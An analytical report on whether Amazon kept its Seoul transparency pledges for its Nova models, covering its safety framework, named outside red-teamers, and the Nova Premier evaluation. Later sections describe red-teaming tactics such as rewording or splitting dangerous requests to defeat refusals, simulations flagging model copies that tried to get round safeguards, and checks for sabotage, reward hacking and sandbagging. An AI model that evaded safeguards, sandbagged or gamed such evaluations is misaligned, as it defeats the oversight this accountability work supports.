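# Amazon's Seoul transparency pledges: what it published about Nova's safety tests and who outside the company took part

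## What Amazon promised at Seoul in May 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are eight voluntary pledges about how companies develop, test and release their most capable AI models. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, agreed to them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the other fifteen: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

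Two of the eight pledges in the Seoul Commitments concern openness. Companies pledge to tell the public how they carry out their safety measures (Commitment VII) and to explain what part outsiders play in checking those measures (Commitment VIII). Amazon made both promises before it launched Nova, its family of AI models, in December 2024.

The pledges are not legally binding, as AWSInsider noted in *Amazon Joins Microsoft, Google in Putting Limits on Its AI Tech*, and the signatories set up no body to enforce them. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed them in the UK government's announcement but added that regulation would have to follow. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, which is a written policy for finding dangerous abilities in its models and deciding what to do about them. The deadline, the only date in the pledges, was the next summit in the series, which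 France held in Paris in February 2025. Amazon published its framework that month. The December 2025 update of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted twelve published frameworks. By then the number of signatories had grown to twenty.

### How companies test for severe harm

The pledges are hard to understand without some knowledge of safety testing. The most direct method is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully, for instance by rewording a request for a dangerous recipe until the model stops refusing. Red teamers can be employees or outsiders. A weak spot they find may matter less than it seems, for example if the recipe is already available in university libraries.

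Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, compared with what they could do without it. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with the model and a comparable group attempts it with, for example, only a search engine. In an invented example, 12 of 40 novices write a workable laboratory plan with the search engine and 22 of 40 do so with the model. Success rises from 30 to 55 per cent, an uplift of 25 percentage points. If both groups had reached 55 per cent, the model would have provided no uplift despite giving out plenty of dangerous information.

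The choice of comparison group matters a great deal. OpenAI's framework, in the passage METR reproduces, measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year keeps the baseline from rising as each new generation of AI becomes an ordinary part of the internet.

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protections. The company sets this level in advance, then tests whether the model has reached it. According to METR, companies derive these thresholds from threat models, which are plausible routes from an AI system to a catastrophe. The most common threat models involve help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Amazon later called its own levels Critical Capability Thresholds.

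### What Amazon had said before, and what it said on signing

Amazon had already publicly described its testing once. Before the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to describe their safety policies. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas it wanted them to cover, including model evaluations and red teaming.

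Amazon's reply, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), mostly covered Titan, an earlier family of models. Amazon said that it brought in external red-teaming vendors for risks that required knowledge its developers lacked, and that independent parties tried by hand to "jailbreak" its models, or get them to break their own rules. It also hired outside firms for penetration testing, in which security specialists try to break into a service. Amazon judged risk by something close to uplift, comparing what a malicious actor could do with the model against "access to the internet alone", and concluded that Titan added no safety risk. The passages on testing named no vendor and gave no results, so readers could not check that conclusion.

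Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group of fifteen academics and researchers, scored six companies' replies against 42 practices that the British government recommended. Amazon came fifth with 58 per cent, while Anthropic led with 82 and Meta came last with 48. The reviewers marked Amazon down because it made no commitment to third-party auditing and did not consider sharing more information with governments. They described their exercise as a rapid review, and one of their complaints looks harsh. They faulted Amazon for not mentioning model cards, but the company had described its AI Service Cards, which give a service's intended uses, limits and sample performance figures, and had said one for Titan was coming. The complaints about auditing and governments are more serious, and they concern subjects that Commitments VII and VIII would cover seven months later.

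Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud arm, was among the industry participants at Bletchley, where governments accepted an increasing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) specifies tests both before and after release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cited a late April 2024 Politico report that three of the four developers that had agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test models before release had not yet given it access. Computer Weekly did not name the four, so we can't tell whether Amazon was one of them, but the report suggests that voluntary testing pledges were not being reliably kept in the months before Seoul.

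When Amazon signed, David Zapolsky, its general counsel and head of global public policy, said the company was "proud to endorse" the commitments. He agreed that companies should be transparent about how they were "managing potential risks of frontier models and honoring their global commitments". This matches Commitment VII in substance and arguably goes a little further, since it also covers how companies keep their promises. He did not mention outside assessors in the statement that the UK government published.

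### Commitment VII: telling the public

The full wording is in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Commitments I to VI set out what a company is to be transparent about. Signatories promise to assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment (I), and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and check whether a model has breached them (II). They promise to explain which protections will keep risks within those thresholds (III) and to state what they will do if a model reaches one, which in the extreme means not developing or deploying it at all (IV). They also promise to keep investing in their ability to do these things (V) and to keep these commitments through internal governance, with people responsible and enough resources (VI).

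Commitment VII then opens with a plain duty to provide "public transparency on the implementation of the above". The word "implementation" matters because publishing a framework is different from publishing how the company applied it to a particular model.

A hypothetical company's framework says that before every launch, outside chemists will test whether the model helps a novice make a nerve agent, and that the launch will wait if it does. In March the company launches a model named Heron. Readers of the framework know what should have happened before the launch, but to learn what did happen, they need another document that gives the test date, the version tested, the result and the decision that followed. If that document comes out in September, Heron's users will have relied on the company's promise for six months, and if it covers a larger model in the same family instead of Heron, they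 will still be relying on it.

Commitment VII is better read as requiring a company to give some account of its actual models as well as publish a framework. The preamble gives some support to the view that the framework is enough, since signatories there undertake to demonstrate how they have met the commitments by publishing one. But Commitment VII would then add nothing to the preamble. Companies also carry out Commitment I afresh for each frontier model, and it is hard to see how they could be open about doing so without giving an account of any actual model. In the same preamble, the signatories affirm, as current best practice, that they will publicly report what their models can and cannot do. A real weakness of the fuller reading is that the signatories never agreed how much detail they must publish or how soon after a launch they must publish it.

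*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks and found commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether companies had kept them. By its scoring, a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would reach 54 per cent, three times the median.

Two exceptions limit the duty to inform the public. A company may withhold information that would increase risk, such as the exact prompts that drew a pathogen recipe out of a model. It may also withhold sensitive commercial information, which might include training methods and release schedules, where disclosure would be "disproportionate to the societal benefit". The wording leaves it unclear whether this proportionality test applies to both exceptions or only to the commercial one. If it applies only to the commercial one, a company may withhold anything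 that would increase risk even slightly. The company decides for itself whether an exception applies, and there is nobody to appeal to. But it would be hard to argue that the date of a test, or the bare fact that a model stayed below a threshold, endangers the public or reveals a trade secret.

The commitment still covers information that a company keeps from the public under these exceptions. Signatories "should still share more detailed information" with trusted actors, including their home governments or a body those governments appoint. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Amazon is the United States. The wording is softer here ("should", and "as appropriate"), and outsiders cannot check whether a company has complied. This channel is meant for information the public may not see, and a company has no duty to announce that it has used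 it. If Amazon says nothing, it may have briefed Washington fully or not at all. A statement from Amazon or from American officials could establish that some exchange took place, but hardly that it was detailed enough.

### Commitment VIII: explaining what outsiders do

Commitment VIII covers outside involvement in assessing the risks of the company's models, the adequacy of its safety framework, and the company's adherence to that framework. Each requires different work. A chemist who red-teams a model learns about its risks, but not whether the company's rules are adequate. A policy specialist can assess the rules without using a model. Someone checking whether the company followed its rules needs access to its internal workings.

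Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) draw nearly the same distinctions in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They separate audits of AI systems, adequacy reviews and compliance reviews. In a compliance review, an independent party assesses whether a company is complying with its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass by following it. Homewood and colleagues argue that these reviews are needed because of an "information asymmetry" in which those who carry out a framework know whether the company is keeping to it, while customers, governments, the public and often the company's own board do not. In May 2025, they named two companies that had committed to commissioning such reviews, Anthropic and G42. They also acknowledge that reviewers bring costs and security risks. They cite a study that found 247 security incidents arising through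 third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020, which is some reason to take the exceptions in Commitment VII seriously.

The signatories list governments, civil society, academics and the public as examples of outsiders. They don't mention commercial testing firms, but the list begins with "such as", so a paid contractor also counts. Readers will probably want to know which kind of outsider took part, since a paid contractor, unlike a government institute, depends on the developer for its fee.

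Under Commitment VIII, signatories promise to explain "how, if at all", outsiders are involved. This is a duty to disclose, not a duty to involve anyone. A company can comply in full by saying that it involves nobody, but not if it involves a dozen laboratories and never mentions them. Other parts of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' text come closer to requiring outside involvement. In the preamble, the signatories affirm external red teaming as a current best practice. Under Commitment I they should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and under Commitment II they should define thresholds with input from trusted actors. None of this obliges a company to let anyone check whether it follows its own framework.

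### The questions to put to Amazon's record

Readers can check whether Amazon kept Commitments VII and VIII by looking up what it published, when, and about which model, as well as who outside the company took part and what they did.

The first question is whether a document describes rules or reports what happened when Amazon applied them. Timing is best measured from the day a model became available to customers, because Commitment I requires an assessment before deployment. It also matters which model a document covers, because companies sell whole families of models at once, and a result for the largest may not apply to the others. The commitments cover only frontier AI, which the signatories defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company could therefore say that a weaker model is exempt, but it should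 say so openly for each model, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a model is exempt or was neglected.

Besides the names of outside participants, it helps to know whether they tested a model themselves or read Amazon's results, whether they worked before or after the launch, and whether their findings appear in their own words or in Amazon's summary. Their access also matters. Homewood and colleagues rank a reviewer's possible sources from public documents and organisation charts, through internal reports and staff interviews, to the models and code themselves. An assessor who has seen only the public documents knows little more than a careful reader of Amazon's website.

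## December 2024 to February 2025: Nova launches, then the safety framework appears

Amazon launched Nova in December 2024, a little over six months after it signed the Seoul Commitments. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova foundation models* lists five models in the first release. Micro, Lite and Pro reply in text, and Pro is the most capable of the three. Canvas makes images and Reel makes short videos. A sixth model, Premier, was still in training. According to AWS's product documentation page *Nova Pro*, Pro launched on 5 December.

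Amazon had not yet published a safety framework when it launched Nova. The framework was not due until the Paris summit two months later, so launching first did not break the company's pledge. But without public thresholds, customers could not know what test result would have stopped the launch.

### What Amazon published about severe risks

The launch announcement has one sentence on the subject, in which AWS wrote that Nova extended its safety measures to combat misinformation, child sexual abuse material and the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The announcement describes no tests.

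Amazon also issued service cards for the new models. AWS (2024) announced one card covering Micro, Lite and Pro together, and one each for Canvas and Reel. The announcement covers fairness, privacy, safety and several other topics but does not mention weapons or cyberattacks. Amazon's later answers for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* seem to reuse some wording from a Nova card, since one passage contains the phrase "In this service card". In that passage, Amazon lists the kinds of testing it does and adds that specialised firms and academics, whom it does not name there, red-team its frontier models for CBRN capabilities.

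The technical report, *The Amazon Nova Family of Models*, has far more. The edition cited here (Amazon, 2025) dates from June 2025, but the company evidently wrote the text around the launch, because it promised a watermark detection tool "soon after launch". One of the outside testers was also referring readers to the report by March 2025. Earlier editions may have differed in detail.

Amazon staff developed more than 300 attack techniques for red teaming Nova. Four outside organisations also took part in the red teaming, three of them testing for risks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

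A Deloitte Consulting team formerly known as Gryphon Scientific asked the model 30 questions to find out whether its scientific knowledge and reasoning could help someone develop or use a biological weapon. The team judged the answers on accuracy and on usefulness to a person seeking to do harm, then probed further into the questions that had drawn "potentially concerning information". The phrase implies that at least some answers worried the testers, but Amazon did not report how many, or what the further probing showed.

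The Gomes Group, a chemistry laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, ran automated tests on 39 hazardous chemicals, including controlled drugs and chemical warfare agents. It also asked the model to classify 362 common chemicals on the NFPA diamond, the coloured hazard label used in the United States, using five prompts per chemical, or 1,810 in total. Two further tests, which were not automated, covered aggregation attacks, in which someone assembles dangerous help from requests that seem harmless one at a time. One involved buying chemicals and the other mixing them remotely. Amazon reported only that accuracy on the hazard labels was consistent whether the testers used one message or several. It did not give the accuracy, and a model that can correctly label a solvent as flammable may not be able to help someone make a nerve agent.

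Nemesys Insights, a firm that assesses national security risks from AI, covered radiological and nuclear weapons. It split eight experts into two teams and gave them a six-hour planning cycle to build and refine plots. In one scenario, a violent group acquired and used cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope. In the other, a group acquired highly enriched uranium and moved it across borders. Nemesys followed these exercises with tests of the model's written answers and uplift studies. The uplift studies should have been the most informative part of the programme, but Amazon didn't publish their size or results.

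The fourth organisation, ActiveFence (now called Alice), mostly tested for harmful content such as hate speech, political misinformation and extremism. It wrote over 9,700 hostile prompts in 20 categories, some of them attempts to manipulate the model or extract sensitive information. In the company's own account, *How Alice Helps Amazon Build Safer Models*, Berger (2025) wrote that the red teaming took place before deployment and that the company had cut the time it needed from weeks to hours. The account is promotional, gives no test results and does not cover weapons, so it is mainly useful for confirming the timing.

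Amazon kept cybersecurity red teaming in-house. Its account of red teaming describes no test of whether Nova could automate AI research, a capability the company would name as a severe risk two months later. Amazon mentioned a new partnership with METR to support its work on monitoring and steering AI systems, but did not say what METR was doing.

For Commitment VIII, the pledge to explain outsiders' part, Amazon's disclosure was a real improvement on its 2023 reply to the British government, which named no vendor. Amazon now gave its partners' names and fields and outlined each method. It also explained why it chose them, citing their work for other AI developers among its reasons.

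The report is much weaker on Commitment VII, the pledge of public transparency, because it has almost no safety results. It does include detailed performance figures. Nova Pro scored 46.9 per cent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with a margin of error of 4.6 points, and human judges preferred Reel's video quality to a rival's in 56.4 per cent of comparisons. The report has no comparable results on weapons. Amazon had good reason to withhold Deloitte's 30 questions, which could guide a malicious reader, but it could have published Deloitte's overall conclusion in a sentence with little risk.

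Amazon also did not specify whether the outsiders tested Micro, Lite or Pro, referring only to "the model" and "our AI models". It said it used the testers' feedback while developing the models, so at least some of the testing must have involved unfinished versions. Customers could not tell whether anyone had repeated the weapons tests on the released version of Pro.

Amazon advertised the Nova models as having "frontier intelligence", and its discussion of responsible AI did not claim that they were exempt from the Seoul pledges. It might have argued that they fell short of the frontier, since by its own measurement Nova Pro scored 11 points below the 58 per cent that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved on GPQA. But it would be inconsistent to exempt models from frontier safety pledges while advertising them to customers as frontier models.

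Amazon does not seem to have subsequently published a separate report applying the Framework to Micro, Lite or Pro. It later used Pro as the predecessor for comparison in its report on Nova Premier. Any results for Pro in that report came out about seven months after customers could start using Pro.

### The Framework's three thresholds

Amazon published its eight-page Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025. The last three pages describe the company's general security practices. Amazon presented the policy as consistent with its endorsement of the Seoul Commitments. Its central promise is not to deploy a frontier model that exceeds a Critical Capability Threshold unless appropriate safeguards are in place.

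There are three such thresholds. A model reaches the one for CBRN weapons if it can give expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, and if that instruction would help materially more than publicly available research and tools.

A model reaches the threshold for offensive cyber operations if it gives a moderately skilled attacker enough extra help to find new, high-value weaknesses in software and to automate their development and exploitation. Such an attacker might have an undergraduate's understanding of the field.

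The third threshold is for automated AI research. A model reaches it if it can do the whole job of researching, building and deploying severely risky frontier models by itself, with no need for human researchers.

These thresholds are all high. A model that greatly helped a trained chemist but not a beginner would stay below the CBRN threshold, and one that did nine-tenths of a research team's work would stay below the threshold for AI research. Other companies have set some of their thresholds lower or added more levels. In the policies that METR compared, Microsoft rates a model as high risk if it meaningfully helps an expert develop a new CBRN threat, and Anthropic has a separate level for help to state weapons programmes. Amazon has only one level for each field, so the Framework requires no extra protection for a model that comes close to a threshold.

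Amazon compares its models with publicly available tools, and gives internet search as an example, but unlike OpenAI it does not fix a year for the comparison. If a rival's chatbot also counts as a publicly available tool, a model could become more dangerous without ever offering much uplift over what is already on the market.

### From test to release decision

Testing under the Framework has two stages. The first, the maximal capability evaluation, is meant to find the most a model can do in each dangerous field. Amazon tests during training and before deployment, and again before any major update that could meaningfully increase a released model's abilities. It uses automated question sets, expert red teaming and uplift studies because it accepts that one kind of test is usually not enough.

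If these tests show that a model can guide a beginner through making a chemical weapon, the evaluation team must report this to the Amazon senior vice president in charge of the model's developers, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The developers then add protections, which might include training the model to refuse such requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. They must also secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because someone who stole them could remove the refusals.

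The safeguards evaluation then tests whether the protections are adequate. If malicious users could still reliably draw out the dangerous ability, Amazon promises not to deploy the model until it has found better protections. Senior leaders approve the protections and review this second evaluation as part of a "go/no-go decision". No one outside Amazon takes part in this process, and one of the people who receive the report runs the organisation that built the model.

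Much depends on the first judgement, which is whether a model has reached a threshold. If it has not, Amazon says only that the results will be reviewed "during launch processes" and does not specify by whom. The rules are also ambiguous about when the second stage, the safeguards evaluation, applies. In one passage Amazon promises this evaluation for every frontier model before deployment, but elsewhere it describes safeguards as a response to a model that has reached a threshold.

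Amazon's promise to hold a model back applies to deployment, and in places specifically to public deployment. This works for a chatbot that could teach strangers to make weapons, but less well for automated AI research, because a company could use a model in place of its researchers for months without releasing it. METR's comparison lists Amazon among the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment but not among the eight with conditions for halting development, although Commitment IV covers both.

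### The promise to publish

One sentence in the Framework bears most directly on Commitment VII. In it, Amazon promises to publish information about a frontier model's safety and security evaluation "in connection with the launch", in documentation such as service cards. This is firmer on timing than the Seoul text, so readers can reasonably expect some evaluation information when a model launches.

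Amazon does not commit to publishing results, covering all three thresholds, identifying the version it tested, reporting the decision that followed, or describing the part outsiders played. A service card stating that the company had evaluated a model for CBRN risks and found it safe to release would satisfy the wording of the commitment. The December technical report, which detailed methods but omitted results, would probably have satisfied it too.

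"In connection with" is also vague. It most naturally means at about the same time, but a company could argue that a report published three months later still concerns the launch. The Framework does not define a frontier model, so Amazon can decide which launches the promise covers. A definition, a deadline and a minimum list of contents would have removed most of this doubt without revealing anything sensitive.

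### What the Framework discloses about outsiders

Amazon thanks METR for "feedback during the development of this Framework". This is the document's clearest case of an outsider helping with the safety policy itself rather than testing a model. It falls under the part of Commitment VIII that covers whether a framework is adequate. The acknowledgement shows that Amazon consulted METR, but Amazon did not publish METR's comments or describe what it changed in response, so readers cannot tell whether METR approved of the framework or its thresholds.

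The Framework says in general terms that outside vendors red-team Amazon's models, as do specialised firms and academics where the subject needs expert knowledge, and that experts help build its private test sets. It names none of them, though the technical report names four. The Framework's appendix also cites outside reviews of the security design of Nitro, the system underlying Amazon's cloud servers, but these provide no evidence about what a Nova model can do.

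Other passages are statements of intent. Amazon says it is "committed to partnering with governments, domain experts, and industry peers" to keep its thresholds and evaluations up to date. It plans to share threat information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and to keep paying outside researchers who find security flaws. It also funds academic research on AI safety. None of these activities is an assessment of a particular model, and the Framework gives no example of a government testing one.

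Commitment VIII also covers the company's adherence to its framework, for which Amazon relies on an internal governance programme. Amazon does not provide for any outside body to check whether the evaluations happened as described or whether senior leaders followed the rules. It also does not state plainly that no outsider has this role, although saying so would have satisfied the pledge. METR credits Amazon's policy with accountability provisions, but it credits all twelve companies' policies with them, and it defines the category by companies' intentions to set up oversight.

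Amazon promised to revisit the Framework at least once a year, so it left itself room to fill these gaps.

### The Seoul Tracker

On 19 February 2025, within days of the Paris deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, announced the first public grading of the signatories. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker was a report card on the sixteen original signatories, which the group had expected to put risk evaluation policies in place by 10 February.

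Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen had failed to publicly fulfil at least one component of the commitment, among them Meta, xAI and Mistral AI. The other six had no missing component, so publishing everything required was evidently not enough for a good grade. The Midas Project found risk thresholds vague and incomplete across the whole group, a criticism that fits Amazon's undefined "appropriate safeguards" fairly well.

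Amazon's letter grade remains unconfirmed. The Midas Project announced only Anthropic's grade and did not say whether Amazon was among the companies that fell short. Amazon's grade can't be determined from the totals either. Amazon may have avoided an F because it had published a framework, but that is a guess about the grading.

It is also unclear whether the Tracker graded Commitments VII and VIII. In the announcement, The Midas Project summed up the Seoul pledges as a promise to implement "red line" risk evaluation policies. That summary fits the thresholds and the response to them better than it fits public transparency or outside involvement. The phrase "every component" could cover all eight pledges or only the contents of a framework.

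The Tracker asked readers not to take its grades too seriously, describing them as one person's opinionated view of the policies as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. In February 2025 there was little evidence of how Amazon was carrying out its policy. The Framework was days old, and the company had not yet published a report applying it to any Nova model. A grader had the policy's text and, at most, the launch documents for models Amazon had released before the policy existed.

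## April to July 2025: the first published evaluation, of Nova Premier

Nova Premier is the first model for which Amazon published an evaluation under its safety framework. It became generally available to cloud customers on 30 April 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Premier, our most capable model for complex tasks* (2025). The original announcement and the model card both give the April date, although a documentation page for Amazon's European cloud, AWS's *Nova Premier*, gives 31 October 2025.

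Some customers had access to Premier before its public release. Amazon told Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which grades the company's disclosures about Premier in the *Amazon Transparency Report*, that it had run a private beta of four to five weeks, open to internal and external customers. Amazon said it carried out further evaluations between the beta and the public release. The Framework restricts public deployment, so the beta did not break its rules, but outside customers were using the model before Amazon had finished evaluating it.

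### What customers could read on launch day

The model card bears the date of the launch, though Amazon could have edited it since. In it, Amazon (2025) judged Premier to be below the Critical Capability Threshold in each of the Framework's three fields: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. The card lists the tests behind each judgement and names Nemesys Insights and METR as outside assessors. It gives no scores for these tests, although it gives detailed results for Premier's general abilities, including a score of 57.1 per cent on a graduate-level science test on which Nova Pro scored 50.0.

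The card also describes the outside red teaming. Innodata and ActiveFence tested for hate speech, extremism and similar content. Nemesys worked through scenarios of attacks on nuclear facilities, and the Gomes Group studied whether chemical synonyms created a weakness. Amazon wrote that Deloitte had tested "an LLM's" knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but did not say that the model was Premier.

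This was enough to keep the Framework's promise to publish information about a model's evaluation "in connection with the launch". It was also a clear improvement on December 2024, when Amazon described methods for the first Nova models but gave no verdicts.

The full evaluation report followed in July, between two and three months after the launch. Two of its references were accessed on 23 June, so Amazon was still working on the text nearly eight weeks after the launch. In the summary, Amazon concluded that Premier was "safe for public release".

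Customers had the verdicts from the first day, but the delay meant they had to wait for some of the evidence. A customer reading the card in May could learn that METR had reviewed the tests on AI research, but not that METR wanted some of them repeated with the safety filters off.

Stanford CRFM gave Amazon no point for disclosing risk evaluations at release because Amazon gave no figures on fairness, robustness and privacy, three of the five kinds of risk it said it had considered. The graders did not object to the delay or to the evidence on severe risks. They also withheld a point because Amazon did not release the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. Keeping this material private is reasonable where the prompts concern weapons, but harder to justify for the tests on AI research.

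### CBRN weapons: what the model knew and what it refused

The July report contains the scores missing from the card. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons, Premier scored 0.84 in biology and 0.66 in chemistry. It scored 0.48 on ProtocolQA, which asks about laboratory procedures, and 0.23 on BioLP-Bench, which tests understanding of biological laboratory protocols.

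Nova Pro scored 0.34 on ProtocolQA, 14 percentage points below Premier. This seems to be among the first weapons-related scores Amazon published for Pro. The score adds little to the record of the December launch, because Amazon's July verdict was about Premier and one laboratory test cannot show whether Pro was below the threshold.

Premier was evidently better at recalling biology than at working with laboratory protocols, which is mildly reassuring because the CBRN threshold concerns practical instruction. But the Framework sets no pass mark for any of these tests, so readers cannot tell what score would have worried Amazon.

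Nemesys used 120 prompts, and three experts scored the model's answers blind to guard against bias. Premier answered 78 of the prompts directly, including 44 tagged as ones it should not answer. Amazon reported a false-negative rate of 61 per cent, where a false negative is a prompt that the model answered but should have refused.

That rate implies that about 72 of the 120 prompts carried the tag. If the other 48 were all acceptable questions, Premier answered 34 of them directly, or 71 per cent, which is only slightly more often than it answered forbidden ones.

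Nemesys concluded that Premier had shown a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to breach the threshold. A model must answer dangerous questions to coach a beginner through building a weapon, and Premier often answered them. But such answers can be vague, wrong or easy to find in a library, and the threshold requires expert-level instruction that helps materially more than existing tools and lets the beginner succeed reliably.

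Scored prompts cannot show whether a model meets the rest of the threshold because, unlike uplift studies, they do not measure how much the model helps a person. According to the model card, Amazon carried out uplift studies with Nemesys, but the card does not give their size or results.

The 61 per cent figure means that Premier's refusals failed more often than they worked, so Amazon's case for releasing it had to rest on the model's limited ability. If the model had been capable enough to cross the threshold, these refusals would have been far from an adequate safeguard.

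### Cyberattacks: a test by Amazon's own staff

Amazon tested Premier's cyber abilities with question sets on security knowledge and with Cybench, a set of forty hacking challenges in a simulated environment. Its own security specialists then red-teamed the model, in part by testing whether it could find serious flaws in unpatched versions of open-source software. They concluded that Premier met the Framework's safety requirements.

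Amazon named no outside assessor in this field, either on the card or in July. It attributed the work to internal teams, which makes it reasonably clear that no outsiders took part and so mostly satisfies Commitment VIII. But the assurance is weak, because the company that wanted to sell the model was the only judge of whether it was too dangerous to release.

### AI research: broken code and flagged behaviour

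The report's most detailed evidence is on automated AI research. Amazon ran Premier and Pro on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning engineering tasks. The model works as an agent, writing code, running it, reading the errors and trying again without human help.

One task was to repair a language model whose embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each word or word fragment, had been deliberately corrupted. Premier compared the damaged table with a clean one and worked out from error messages that the model had 13 layers, not 12. Premier then submitted a version that crashed when the scoring program tried to load it, so it received no valid score.

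Another task was to make a training script run faster on four high-end chips without changing its results. Premier found several of the obvious settings to adjust, such as doubling the batch size from 16 to 32, but had trouble with mismatched configuration files and memory limits. A third task was to rebuild a language model using only a short list of permitted operations. Premier's first attempt crashed. After further attempts the code ran, with an error level of about 7.84, roughly the same as the pretrained model it started from.

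Amazon described these results in mild terms, calling the model's shortcomings "opportunities". Overall, it concluded that Premier could start complex pieces of work but could not join the steps into a full research project.

Amazon also ran simulations in which several copies of the model collaborated or competed on a research goal. A separate red-teaming agent invented a new scenario for each round, and a panel of AI judges scored each copy's behaviour from -2 (clearly unsafe) to +2 (clearly safe). The judges looked for unsafe use of tools, attempts to get round safeguards and disregard for the simulation's rules.

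Over 100 rounds, the judges flagged some behaviour for review in 56 per cent of scenarios with Premier and 33 per cent with Pro. They flagged 32.2 per cent of individual copies of Premier and 17.4 per cent of those of Pro. If the rounds were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 23-point gap in flagged scenarios is about 10 to 36 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

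Amazon said that a more capable model engages in more complex interactions, which offer more behaviour to flag. This explanation is plausible, but Amazon gave no breakdown of the flags that would let readers check it. A copy that ignored a minor limit in the simulation and one that disabled a safeguard could both count as flagged.

The company added that, on review, none of the behaviour crossed the Framework's critical thresholds. This is probably true but not very informative, because the threshold in this field concerns whether a model can replace human researchers, and the simulation mostly measured whether the model behaved safely. A model that was very bad at research could misbehave in every round without crossing the threshold.

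### What METR did

METR, which had created the RE-Bench benchmark, reviewed the full transcripts of six RE-Bench tasks, as well as logs from the simulations. It corrected for problems caused by the scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools, and re-scored Premier's submissions by hand.

METR was blunter than Amazon, finding that every solution it examined either did not work or performed materially worse than the reference solution. It saw no sign that refusals had made Premier look less capable than it was, and thought more runs would almost certainly strengthen the finding that Premier could not automate research. It also thought better prompting or modest further training was unlikely to change the result, but advised Amazon to test again as the model changed.

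METR found no early signs in the simulation logs of sabotage, strategic deception or reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. But it noted that policy filters had been active, and recommended repeating some of the tests with safeguards disabled to rule out sandbagging, in which a model performs below its true ability. Amazon published this advice but did not report repeating the tests.

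### Tests with the filters on

METR's point about the simulations applies more widely. The Framework's maximal capability evaluation is meant to find the "outer bounds" of a model's abilities, before the separate safeguards evaluation. Amazon has since referred the OECD to both the Premier report and the Framework's section on testing for critical capabilities, so it apparently regards the report's tests as the ones the Framework requires.

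Running a capability test with filters on can make a model look weaker than it is. Suppose a model can solve 30 of 40 hacking challenges, but a filter stops it on 25 of those 30. It will score 5, yet anyone who bypasses the filter could use it to solve all 30. Industry guidance supports testing without filters. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes thresholds as capabilities that would pose intolerable risk "in the absence of sufficient safeguards".

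By that standard, the simulations were not a maximal capability evaluation. The RE-Bench results are more reliable, because a filter does not explain why code runs and then crashes. Premier was also so far from replacing human researchers that testing it with the filters off would probably have led to the same conclusion.

The cyber evidence is more troubling because Amazon supported its conclusion by pointing to the model's "capable guardrails", including refusals and content filters that took effect when testers asked about more advanced techniques. This evidence about safeguards may show that an ordinary customer could not get much help with an attack, but it cannot show what the model would do for someone who got past them. The forty challenges test the model's ability more directly, and Amazon would have had a stronger case if it had based its conclusion on them.

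The Nemesys study has a milder version of the same problem. By the arithmetic above, Premier gave no direct answer to about 28 of the prompts it was supposed to refuse. That was the right behaviour, but it left the testers with little evidence of how well the model could have answered those prompts.

Amazon could fairly reply that tests with the filters on reflect what customers use, and that the Framework calls for both kinds of evaluation. Amazon could have settled the matter by publishing results with and without the filters. Stanford CRFM awards a separate point for that comparison, which Amazon did not receive.

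### Whether the reviewers were independent auditors

Amazon has called Nemesys and METR "independent auditors", but METR has been wary of that description. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier statement about its work on GPT-4 and Claude, METR wrote it had not intended to claim to have audited anything. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, without the access a proper evaluation needed, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would inform release decisions. On a later version of its home page, which features its study of early-2025 AI tools, METR said it did not yet have formal arrangements for third-party evaluation.

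For Premier, METR reviewed evidence that Amazon had produced. It read and re-scored full transcripts, which is far more thorough than reading a summary, and it was willing to criticise the method. But Amazon chose the "representative" logs that METR saw, whereas an auditor of company accounts chooses which transactions to examine. Amazon's account does not describe METR running any tests on the model itself.

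Nemesys had a more hands-on role and did more than read what Amazon gave it, but it was closer to a specialist tester than an auditor. Amazon said the joint work was also meant to "formalize capability thresholds and assessment metrics". A firm that helps define a measure and then applies it is not well placed to judge whether the measure is right. METR had likewise given feedback on the Framework before it assessed a model against one of the thresholds.

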